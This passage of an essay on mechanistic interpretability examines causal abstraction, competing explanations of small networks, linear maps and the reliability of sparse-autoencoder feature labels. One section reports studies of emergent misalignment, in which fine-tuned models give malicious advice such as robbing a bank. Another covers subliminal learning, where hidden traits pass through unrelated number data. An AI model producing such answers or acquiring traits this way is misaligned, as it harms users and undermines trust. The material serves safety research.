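Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much stronger result about neural networks. If we put no limit on the alignment map, then under five assumptions every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The result covers interventions that copy values from one run into another, which are the ones researchers normally use. The assumptions are:

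- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, the second holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights. They accept that the third can fail in theory but cite evidence that language models can produce nearly all outputs in practice.

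The four-input network violates the second assumption. Its hidden units are all 0 for both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), so no map, however complicated, can recover the value of x₁ from them. An algorithm that copies x₁ into an inner variable and later compares it with x₂ is therefore not an abstraction of this network. Causal structure thus rules out some algorithms, at least when a network discards information.

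A different network for the same task, one that produces different activations for each of the sixteen inputs, shows how the proof works. In this example, the algorithm has one inner variable, B₁, for whether the first two values in an input are equal. If we number the inputs from 1 to 16, the map translates the activations for input 5 into the pair (5, 5), those for input 9 into (9, 9), and so on. We assign the first number in each pair to B₁ and keep the second as a spare. Either number identifies the whole input, so a lookup table can turn the first one into the correct value of B₁.

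We copy the first number from a run on input 9 into a run on input 5. No input produces the resulting pair, (9, 5), so we can choose which activations it translates back into. We run the algorithm on input 5 with the value of B₁ from input 9, then choose any unused activations that make the network give the same output. There are only 16 × 16 − 16 = 240 of these mixed pairs, and activations vary continuously, so we can't run out of unused activations. Once we have chosen activations for every mixed pair, the network passes every test.

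The map in this proof contains the algorithm's answers to all 240 questions, so the network only has to turn each setting we chose into the output we chose it for.

Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. Putnam's dictionary covered only what the rock actually did, while this map also gives the right result under interventions. Chalmers could object that the map doesn't assign B₁ to a separate physical part of the network. But the same objection would apply to rotations, and researchers needed a rotation to find the logic circuit in a trained network.

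### What happened when researchers trained the maps

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. The simplest assigned groups of units to the algorithm's variables, the second was a rotation, and the most powerful was a reversible neural network, which can transform activation space in complicated, nonlinear ways.

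The first experiment used the task with two pairs of objects, coding each object as four numbers. The network had three layers of 16 units and was right more than 99% of the time. With rotations, the share of swaps that changed the output as the algorithm predicted (the IIA) was much lower in the third layer than in the first two, which might suggest that the comparisons take place early in the network. The reversible maps gave no support for that conclusion, because their IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on networks with random weights. As training went on, the scores of simpler maps gradually caught up.

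The results were more extreme in the language-model experiments. The task was to continue texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm checks the order of the names, then picks the second name if the order is ABAB and the first if it is ABBA. Sutter and colleagues looked for this algorithm in four Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Reversible maps reached an IIA of 100% in all four models while the models' weights were still random. Only the two larger models learned the task. The largest began to learn it at about step 3,000, but a complex map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. Rotations came close to a perfect score only at the end, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy.

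These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves its task. A random network still carries information about its input, and a powerful map trained on a million interventions can learn to extract the pattern of names and control the output.

The test sentences were new, but they contained names from the training sentences. In an additional experiment on the 410-million-parameter model, Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing. No map then worked on the random model, but on the trained model the reversible map was still perfect and the rotation did reasonably well. The paper's main text reports only that maps fail to generalise to new names, and omits the more interesting result that they can do so on the trained model. A strict enough test can apparently distinguish a trained network from a random one even when the map is very flexible.

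In another experiment, researchers chose the algorithm each network would use. Each input contained three pairs of objects, and the correct answer was "true" if the middle pair matched and at least one of the outer pairs did too. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then combines the results with OR. The other checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one outer pair matches, then combines the results with AND. The researchers trained one network to store the first algorithm's intermediate results in its second layer, and another network to store the second algorithm's results there. They then looked for both algorithms in that layer of each network.

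| Algorithm in the network | IIA for that algorithm, rotation | IIA for the other algorithm, rotation | IIA for the other algorithm, reversible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ANDs, then OR | about 100% | about 75% | almost 100% |
| One OR, then AND | about 100% | about 65% | 100% |

Rotations identified the right algorithm both times, while the reversible maps barely distinguished the two algorithms. This is the best evidence in the paper for restricting the maps, although training had placed the intermediate results in particular units, where they were easy to find with a rotation.

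In the task with two pairs, reversible maps succeeded for two of the three algorithms. They failed for the third, which copies the first object into an inner variable, with an IIA of about 50%. Geiger and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the maps are hard to find, but their remark that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn them is too broad.

Sutter and colleagues investigated why. With 1,000 training examples, the map for this algorithm reached over 99% accuracy on those examples, but with 1.28 million it stayed at or below 55%, even on the examples it had trained on. The network gave each of 1.28 million inputs different activations, so they still contained the information about the first object. But in the third layer, the closest inputs with the same output were about 270 times closer together than the closest inputs with different outputs. The first object's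 identity survived only in tiny differences that had little effect on the network's output. How hard a map is to learn may therefore be evidence about how a network works, but relying on it doesn't avoid the theorem's consequences in general. For the language models, training the map often made no visible progress for thousands of steps and then suddenly succeeded.

### Thousands of explanations of XOR

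Rival explanations can also arise without a complicated map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. Their main example computes XOR (1 when its two inputs differ) and has two hidden layers of three units each and one output.

They searched in two directions. In one, they started with circuits, deleting every possible combination of units and connections, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed every consistent way to interpret its units as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. In the other direction, they started with two algorithms for XOR and tried to match the steps of each to groups of units. They found 159 matches with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

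Shagrir's gate helps explain how one circuit can have so many interpretations. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, about 0.5 when one of them is 1, and about 1 when both are. The unit computes OR if we count every activation above 0.25 as 1, and AND if we count only those above 0.75 as 1. Connecting several such units in a row increases the number of possible interpretations.

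Méloux and colleagues then varied the size of the network. The median number of explanations rose steeply.

| Units in each hidden layer | Circuit interpretations | Perfect matches with an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

None of the networks had just one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had just one perfect match. The search covered only the sparser circuits, so the true counts per network are higher. A search of just the last few layers of a larger network, which distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, found 3,209 valid circuits.

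The totals overstate the problem because many of the circuits overlap, and Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two parts of the network as two incompatible explanations. Their test for circuits is also weak. It compares only the final outputs after removing the rest of the network, and there are only four possible inputs on which rival explanations could give different outputs. When the researchers trained one network to compute several logic gates, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates.

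Still, the 159 matches passed every interchange test, and the search that found them used no rotations or other translations, so limiting researchers to simple changes of variables would not rule them out.

An intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* to argue that an intervention's effect also depends on how the rest of the system responds. They recommend deriving predictions about intermediate quantities from each rival account, then testing where the predictions differ.

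### Two accounts of networks that multiply permutations

Closer study of a network's structure can sometimes resolve a dispute over which computation it performs. For example, Wu and colleagues took up a dispute about networks that combine two reorderings of five objects, a task called group multiplication. Chughtai and colleagues had concluded that such networks represent each reordering as a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and favour the answer whose matrix fits the product. Stander and colleagues studied networks for the same task and described a different algorithm, which sorts reorderings into families called cosets.

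One such family contains all the reorderings that move the object in place 3 to place 1. If the first reordering belongs to this family and the second moves the object in place 1 to place 4, the combined reordering moves the object in place 3 to place 4. Enough facts like this determine the combined reordering without using any matrices.

Both accounts fit a good deal of the evidence. Wu and colleagues reconciled parts of the two by describing the weights in more detail. That may settle the dispute for the networks where their explanation supported a strong proof of accuracy, but the other networks could work partly in some other way. None of this work required knowing what the five objects were.

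A wrong account could also fail on any of thousands of possible inputs here, compared with only four in the XOR networks. The proofs add a further check by penalising an explanation for whatever it leaves out.

### Which maps to allow

Geiger and colleagues are willing to accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm the theorem covers. But they don't think every such implementation explains much, so they still need a reason to prefer some maps over others.

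The most common restriction allows only linear maps, such as rotations. It worked in the experiment with known algorithms, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify their intuition that linear maps show what a network is really doing. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, look for a justification in the design of transformers. Several parts of a transformer, including the one that produces the final scores for each word, can only take weighted sums of the activations. The researchers prove that if such a part can recover a feature, the relevant information must lie in the same linear subspace whatever the context. They also trained a small transformer, with a non-linear output stage in place of the usual linear one,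 to do division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. In one run, the network was about 95% accurate, but a linear probe on the same activations was only about 20% accurate. In other runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded.

The experiment supports the idea that linear outputs encourage linear features. The theorem is limited because it applies only to features that Saurez and colleagues already assume a linear part can recover. Transformers also have non-linear parts, which could use information stored in other ways. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a sequence by using a vector's direction for each symbol and its size for the symbol's position, which no linear map can separate. But they know of no pretrained language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. Linear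 maps are therefore a sensible first choice for language models, though failing to find an algorithm with them doesn't prove that it is absent.

Simplicity is hard to apply as a criterion. We could count the map's length against the explanation. The map in the proof would then score badly, because it stores 240 answers to reveal an algorithm that can be written in one line. But we would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter map, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to do that. Researchers never settled the same argument about probes. Preferring the simplest algorithm raises a similar problem. Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should reject an entirely different explanation because it needs one more node, and in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation.

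Geiger and colleagues put more hope in variables that are native to how the network works. They argue that if an algorithm's variables are foreign to the network, there is little reason to expect the network to process new inputs as the algorithm does. They don't define "native" precisely. Forbidding interventions that produce activations the network never reaches by itself isn't enough, because the activations chosen in the proof can be as close as we like to ones that real inputs produce.

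A stricter test would require the activations after an intervention to resemble those for an input that really has the copied property. The earlier rotation example passes, because copying d₁ gave the values 0 and 1.41, the same values the layer contains when both pairs differ. The map in the proof would usually fail, because it selects activations only by the output they produce. This test doesn't depend on meaning either, since the property can be a relation between numbers, such as whether x₁ equals x₂.

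The remaining proposal is to select the algorithm by content. In the cases that Sutter and colleagues studied, the three algorithms for the task with two pairs have the same inputs and outputs, with the same meanings, so we would need to know what the hidden states represent to choose between them. But if hidden states get their content from their place in the algorithm, as Geiger and colleagues suggest, we have to choose the algorithm before we can know that content. Shea's theory could avoid this circle by fixing content through correlations and training history. But a defender of causal structure could use the same correlations and history to choose the algorithm directly.

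The case for semantic content is stronger when the question is how to group a system's inputs and outputs. An isolated copy of Shagrir's gate can be described as an AND gate or as an OR gate, and both descriptions use equally simple maps. To choose between the two descriptions, we have to look at what the gate drives or at what people take its voltages to mean.

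## Whether content explains or predicts what causal structure leaves out

Two descriptions of a network can give the same results for every input tried so far but different results for a new one. In the four-input network, B₁ is 1 when the first two inputs are equal. We have read this as "this pair is the same", but we could also read it as "this pair has an even sum". When every input is 0 or 1, a pair is the same exactly when its sum is 0 or 2, so the two readings give the same results for all sixteen input combinations and on every interchange test.

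### Same or even

The readings differ on larger whole numbers. As before, a and b are the differences within the first and second pairs, and the final sum is |a − b| − 0.99(a + b).

| Input | a | b | Final sum | Network | Answer for "same" | Answer for "even sum" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0.02 | no match | no match | match |
| (0, 2, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1.97 | match | match | no match |
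| (0, 200, 0, 1) | 200 | 1 | 0.01 | no match | match | no match |

Someone who had settled on "even sum" after testing 0s and 1s would get the first two rows wrong. The hidden units carry enough information to answer either question, because the difference between two whole numbers is even exactly when their sum is. But the later layers treat a difference of 2 much like a difference of 1 and unlike a difference of 0, so "same" better meets Harding's criterion of use.

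"Same" isn't a perfect predictor either. It correctly predicts the network's answers for all whole numbers up to 199, but not in the third row, where one difference is 200 times the other.

Someone who thinks causal structure is enough can reply that the weights alone predict all three outputs, including the one that "same" predicts incorrectly. On this view, "same" is a handy summary of what the arithmetic does over a certain range of inputs. The reply is correct about prediction.

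Causal structure doesn't explain why the third output is a mistake. Earlier, its defender could list the sixteen correct outputs and count the departures from them, but that list is the same for both readings, which require different outputs for (0, 200, 0, 1). If the designers wanted a network that compares pairs for sameness, "no match" is a rare failure of a method that nearly always works. If they wanted one that compares even and odd sums, it is a lucky success for a method that is wrong about half the time on larger numbers. The arithmetic that produces the 0.01 is the same in both cases.

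The defender can still state the standard without semantic content, since "x₁ = x₂" mentions no shapes or faces. But we can't tell from the weights or a training set of 0s and 1s that this was the standard the network had to meet, because that depends on what the designers wanted.

### Prediction as a measure of explanation

Geiger and colleagues argue that a computational explanation is valuable largely because it predicts behaviour nobody has observed yet. Suppose a child passes the matching test with faces, and we say she follows the logic circuit's algorithm. We should then expect her to pass with arrows too, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, we should conclude that her inner state represents sameness only within a limited domain, if it represents sameness at all. We therefore have to test claims about content against evidence from new cases.

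They also suggest that a short description should be predictive because people and neural networks both tend to learn solutions that can be stated briefly. The principles that describe a task concisely may therefore be the ones a good learner uses. There is some evidence that networks begin to generalise when an algorithm replaces memorised answers.

This is a reason to prefer some algorithms to others, but not yet a reason to prefer algorithms with meanings attached. Once we know how the child codes arrows, we can predict her answers from the unlabelled circuit. But we can't predict from the circuit whether she will code arrows in a way that lets the old comparison apply. "She represents whether two things are the same" implies that she will, whereas "she represents whether two faces match" doesn't. A content label can therefore be a testable guess about which new inputs an old mechanism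 will handle.

### Predicting when a language model will be right

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing a model's internal algorithm on familiar prompts helps to predict its mistakes on unfamiliar ones. They used five tasks and mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one task, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two limits. The algorithm checks the price against each limit and answers "yes" if the price passes both checks.

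Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, works as follows:

1. Using familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, find the part of its activations that holds a variable of the algorithm. The search uses rotations.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and record the value of that part.
3. Copy the value into runs on the familiar prompts, and check how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

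If the copied value usually has the predicted effect, the model has probably computed the variable properly, and its answer to the new prompt is more likely to be right. The simplest version of this check compares the outputs with the model's own answer to the new prompt, so it doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

To make the new prompts, Huang and colleagues changed details that should make no difference, such as the currency sign, or added typing errors. They scored each method by how often it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table compares counterfactual simulation with two other methods, one that uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer and one that trains a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt.

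| Change to the prompts | Counterfactual simulation | Model's confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency format | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Names from another language, in the task of completing "Kristi gave it to" | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| A distracting passage before multiple-choice questions | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten new settings, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. The probe's results show why the causal step matters. The probe scored 0.96 on familiar price questions, but much of what it had learned was evidently a correlation that disappeared when the dollar sign was removed.

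In general, the better a set of activations did on interchange tests, the better it predicted whether the model would answer correctly, but this stopped holding near a perfect score. Some activations in early layers controlled the output very well but predicted its correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model computes the variables in those activations easily, whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

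In this study, the researchers used causal structure to predict whether an answer would be correct, but they relied on content to set up the problem. They treated the lira sign as an irrelevant change because it leaves the question about the price the same, which is a judgement about what the prompt means. Calling an answer correct also requires a standard. Their result therefore supports a division of labour in which meaning defines the task and a causal variable, whatever we call it, predicts performance on it.

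### Persona features

A feature's name might explain or predict more when a model's behaviour changes in ways that its training task gives no reason to expect. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training the language model GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect after training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

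To find out what the extra training had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after the training and kept the 1,000 features whose activity rose most. They then added each feature to the original model's activations to see which produced malicious answers. Subtracting the ten strongest from the retrained models' activations reduced misalignment. The researchers named the features only after these tests, by reading the texts that activate them.

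The most powerful feature, which the researchers named "toxic persona", was active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Its change in activity separated all the misaligned models in the comparison from the aligned ones, whatever subject the bad training data covered. The feature was already clearly more active when 5% of the training data was bad, but the usual tests detected no misalignment until 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data was bad.

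The feature would have been just as good a detector if it had been called "number 10". Wang and colleagues found it by measuring activity and intervening, so in this part of the study content was used only as a name for a causal variable.

Content seems more useful for explaining why training a model on bad car advice should lead it to recommend bank robbery. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Activating a malicious character makes the bad advice more likely, so the extra training strengthens that character, along with its other habits. A defender of causal structure can restate this without characters by saying that certain strings tended to occur together in the original text, so the model came to produce them through a shared feature. That may well be true, but anyone trying to predict which other strings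 the model would produce would probably start by thinking about what such a character would say.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. In several smaller models, they took the 200 features whose activity had risen most for each type of bad advice. They chose about 30 of these per model, largely because their descriptions mentioned things like manipulation or attempts to make a model drop its restrictions. They also drew 50 features at random from the same pool for comparison. They steered each model with each feature and recorded the highest rate of misaligned answers the feature produced while the model stayed mostly coherent.

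| Model | Features chosen by description (average) | Random features (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

By contrast, the increase in a feature's activity did not predict how strongly it steered the model. This is the best evidence in these studies that labels can predict something a simple numerical ranking misses. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rightly warn that a description which predicts when a feature is active does not yet show what the feature causes. Here the descriptions were also a useful but imperfect guide to what the features cause, since only a fifth of the chosen features produced misalignment.

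The comparison may have favoured the chosen group, because Vetter and colleagues also gave priority to features that had risen for more than one type of advice and tried extra steering strengths on the promising ones. A description is also itself a summary of which texts activate a feature, so a defender of causal structure can attribute the prediction to those texts.

Meaning was less useful for predicting the effects of training data. Vetter and colleagues found web documents, many about villains and domination, that strongly activate the harmful features. Training on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on synthetic questions and answers derived from the same content did. The form of the text evidently mattered as well as its subject.

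Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used meaning to find the relevant directions before any harmful training. He had one language model read the same answers under two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. The differences between the two sets of activations were similar across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf removed those directions from the model's activations throughout the harmful training, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions made no difference.

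To choose where to intervene, Nadaf therefore relied on a hypothesis about content, that the training would use the model's representation of a reckless speaker. However, the result comes from a single model, and removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. So the directions may matter for learning from this kind of data more generally, not just for the spread of misalignment.

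In all these experiments, whenever the meaning differed, the words did too. Reckless and cautious instructions are different strings, and the network responds to the strings. The results show that content can help people find a causal variable and guess its effects, but they don't show that content makes a difference when the form stays fixed.

### Traits that pass through unrelated numbers

*Subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, suggests that the content of training data can fail to predict what a model learns from it. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything besides numbers, then trained a "student" copy of the original model on the remaining lists. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often, though the lists didn't mention animals.

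A toy example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model has one trainable weight, w, which starts at 1. The model outputs the number 0.5w, and its preference for owls is 2w. The multipliers 0.5 and 2 are set at random when the model is created and then stay fixed. Training the teacher to prefer owls more strongly raises its w to 1.2, which also raises its number from 0.5 to 0.6. A student with the same starting values learns to output 0.6 by raising w to 1.2, which raises its preference for owls from 2 to 2.4. But if another student's preference for owls is −2w, the same training lowers it from −2 to −2.4.

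The number 0.6 has this effect on the first student only because teacher and student share the same accidental connection, not because the number itself means "owl". Cloud and colleagues offered a theoretical argument of this kind for models with the same starting weights, and found no transfer between models with different ones.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the connections in real language models are accidental too. A meaningful connection might link cats with the number 9, because cats are said to have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights before making both teacher and student from it. The noise should weaken the transfer of a preference if meaningful connections carry it, by obscuring them, and strengthen the transfer if accidental connections carry it, by creating more of them. The transfer became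 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that this doesn't prove that accidental connections are the main cause in models without added noise.

Something with a recognisable meaning can still pass through the numbers. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations in roughly one direction. Students trained on the teacher's numbers developed a closely aligned shift. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference.

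Students also picked up random directions, but without acquiring any recognisable trait, so the process works the same way whether or not a direction means anything to us. "Love of cats" describes what one direction does when somebody asks about animals, but it doesn't help explain how the student acquired that direction, so content here was little more than a name for a causal variable.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a trait with no evident meaning, the ability to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights. Students learned this from unrelated data, though not as well as their teachers, and the effect was significant only when they trained on the teacher's probabilities and not just on its chosen outputs. In another task, counting letters, a single direction could not fully explain the improvement. The best steering vector raised a model's accuracy from 27.3% to 48.8%, while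 subliminal training raised it to 59.8%.

### How far the accidental explanation goes

The claim that traits pass only between models with matching starting points now needs correcting. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small models from the Pythia family. They counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal was higher than in every control student, and measured how much it had risen in those cases.

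| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer also occurred between Pythia and a model family with a different design. A shared starting point makes the effect much stronger here, but transfer can occur without one. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its numbers, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. But much of the signal there came from the teacher's probabilities for animal names.

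A link that appears in two models with different starting weights can't be only an accident of those weights. Perhaps both models learned it from similar text, in which case some of it might be meaningful. The link might also come from something more mundane that the models share, such as a similar way of splitting text into pieces. Tang and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

Meaning also helps to predict which traits a student will acquire. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how each teacher changed a student's preferences among 30 answers, such as 30 colours. A teacher that preferred emerald could increase the student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75% of their tests, some other answer gained more than the teacher's preferred one. Related answers gained more on average than unrelated ones in all 30 set-ups they tried, which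 included different models and data made of chemical symbols or computer code.

If the connection between traits and numbers were as random as Hadley and Gultepe suggest, there would be little reason to expect this pattern. Knowing that emerald is a kind of green helps predict what the student will learn, but so do measurements of the network. In one set-up, Zhao and Zhong added the teacher's shift in activations to an untrained student and recorded which colours became more likely. The results correlated at 0.80 with what students later learned from the numbers, though the correlation for trees was only 0.35. The activations already contain the similarity between emerald and green, so the label sums up a causal fact that researchers can measure without it.

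In other cases the label predicts badly. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with a standard instruction telling the student that it was Qwen, a model from the company Alibaba Cloud. At the best training setting, the student named wolves 50.4% of the time when the same instruction was present, but only 12.9% of the time with no instruction. "This model prefers wolves" gives no hint of that difference. Nief and colleagues could explain much of the effect for other animals by the changes that training had made to the processing of the word "Qwen". (They also found that subliminal learning disappears when training adjusts all of a model's weights, but Tang and colleagues observed it under those conditions in a small Pythia model.)

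Even saying that a student model "prefers" owls may overstate what it learned. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that earlier studies of preferences used teachers that liked the thing being tested. If a student of an owl-loving teacher names owls more often, it might have acquired the preference or only a tendency to mention owls. Training students on numbers from a teacher that hated owls would help distinguish the two. If those students also named owls more often, they would have picked up the concept without the teacher's attitude to it.

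## Whether the meanings assigned to features are reliable

The same change in a network can be described as "prefers owls" or "mentions owls", and the two descriptions lead to different predictions. Labels such as "toxic persona" also have competing alternatives. If explaining a network requires saying what its features represent, the explanation can be no better than the labels, and researchers now leave most of the labelling to language models.

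### How a feature gets its label and its score

A sparse autoencoder can produce millions of features, far too many for people to name by hand. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Run the network on a large collection of text and save passages that strongly activate the feature.
2. Ask a language model to describe what these passages have in common.
3. Give the description to a language model acting as judge, and check how well it predicts where the feature is active in other passages.

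The third step scores the label. In the original version, which OpenAI researchers published in 2023, the judge predicts the feature's activation on every word, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Two tests that need less computation are now common. In *detection*, the judge identifies which passages activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, the judge sees a passage with some words marked and decides whether those words are the ones that activate the feature. Researchers often report the chance that the judge ranks a random activating example above a random non-activating one, which is 0.5 if the judge guesses.

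Suppose a feature is active on ten passages, nine about coffee and one about coffins. A judge with the label "coffee" accepts the nine, rejects the tenth, and correctly rejects ten passages on which the feature is inactive. Each coffee passage beats every inactive one, and the coffin passage ties with them, which counts as half:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

The label looks excellent, although it is wrong about a tenth of the passages that activate the feature.

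In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet using Llama 3.1 and publicly available autoencoders. They could extract features and steer the model with them, but the steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context. Features with similar themes were also hard to tell apart. The paper's title describes a mismatch between a feature's label and what activates it. "Coffee" and "coffin" begin with the same four letters, so a feature that responds to both may partly track spelling, which the label "coffee" doesn't indicate.

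Ronge and colleagues point out that a label made in this way also rests entirely on what activates the feature, not on what the feature does. Under the stricter definition they adopt, part of a model represents a concept only if it is active when the concept appears in the input and manipulating it changes the concept's role in the output. The score tests only the first condition. Anthropic's example of the second involved a feature labelled "transit infrastructure". When asked for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store, Claude normally answered "Walk", but with the feature set to five times its maximum, it answered "Walk across the bridge". That answer fits the label, but the label "bridges" would fit at least as well.

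### Three ways for a label to fail

Three different things can go wrong with a label, and the four-input network has a simple example of each.

| Failure | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The words are wrong | h₃ + h₄ represents whether the shapes differ | Changing the shapes has no effect on h₃ + h₄ |
| The network doesn't use the feature | h₁ − h₂ represents which shape has the higher code | The later layers use only h₁ + h₂ |
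| The content is not determinate | h₃ + h₄ represents whether the faces differ, or only whether the inputs differ | Both labels fit every intervention on the network |

In the second example, the label would get a perfect score. h₁ − h₂ is 1 on (1, 0, 0, 0) and −1 on (0, 1, 0, 0), so we can always tell from the difference which shape has the higher code. But if we swap the values of h₁ and h₂, the output stays at 0.01.

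A wrong label is a reason to look for a better one, since another label may still be right. A feature the network doesn't use is a problem for purely causal accounts too. A causal account that included h₁ − h₂ as a step in the computation would be just as mistaken. Only the third failure counts against semantic content itself. If nothing about a network, its training or its use makes one label correct, there is no fact about what the feature means.

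### Features in networks that have learned nothing

The best-known evidence against automatic labels mostly concerns the second failure. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with versions that had random weights, using 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and acted as judge.

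In the smallest models, the random versions had lower fuzzing scores than the trained versions, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, and in the largest model the scores overlapped. Another control kept the trained weights but replaced each word's input vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared. The labels from this control scored close to chance.

The control suggests why random networks score so highly. A random network still gives each word a fixed vector, and multiplying that vector by fixed random weights produces another fixed vector. An autoencoder can therefore find a direction that responds to a certain word, and "active on this word" may be an accurate label for it. But the high scores don't show that training created the feature or that the network uses it.

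Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In the trained models, the spread increased from layer to layer, which fits the idea that later features are more abstract, whereas features in the random models tended to stay tied to one or a few words. The standard score did not reflect this difference, and they explicitly do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

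Even in a trained network, an autoencoder may not find the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations by adding a few feature directions at a time from a list of 3,200, so they knew which features an autoencoder should find. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder each captured 71% of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, the type that Heap and colleagues had used, recovered 43%. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations well because they found the most frequent features, which account for most of the activity.

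Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. The partly random versions did almost as well as the fully trained ones:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting activations from labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding features that match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
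| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

However, partly random directions can still reflect a good deal of learning. One version kept each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, training could still give each direction a component of up to 0.6 perpendicular to that start. The last row is more worrying for defenders of labels, because editing is a causal test. Evidently, editing a feature can control a model even if the feature isn't a unit the model uses.

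Other evidence suggests that individual features are partly products of the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists duplicated features, split features and features that change with the random starting point among the known problems. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that separately trained autoencoders may differ in their individual features but match in the larger subspaces those features occupy. If so, labels for groups of related features may be more dependable than labels for single ones.

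### What survives comparison with a random network

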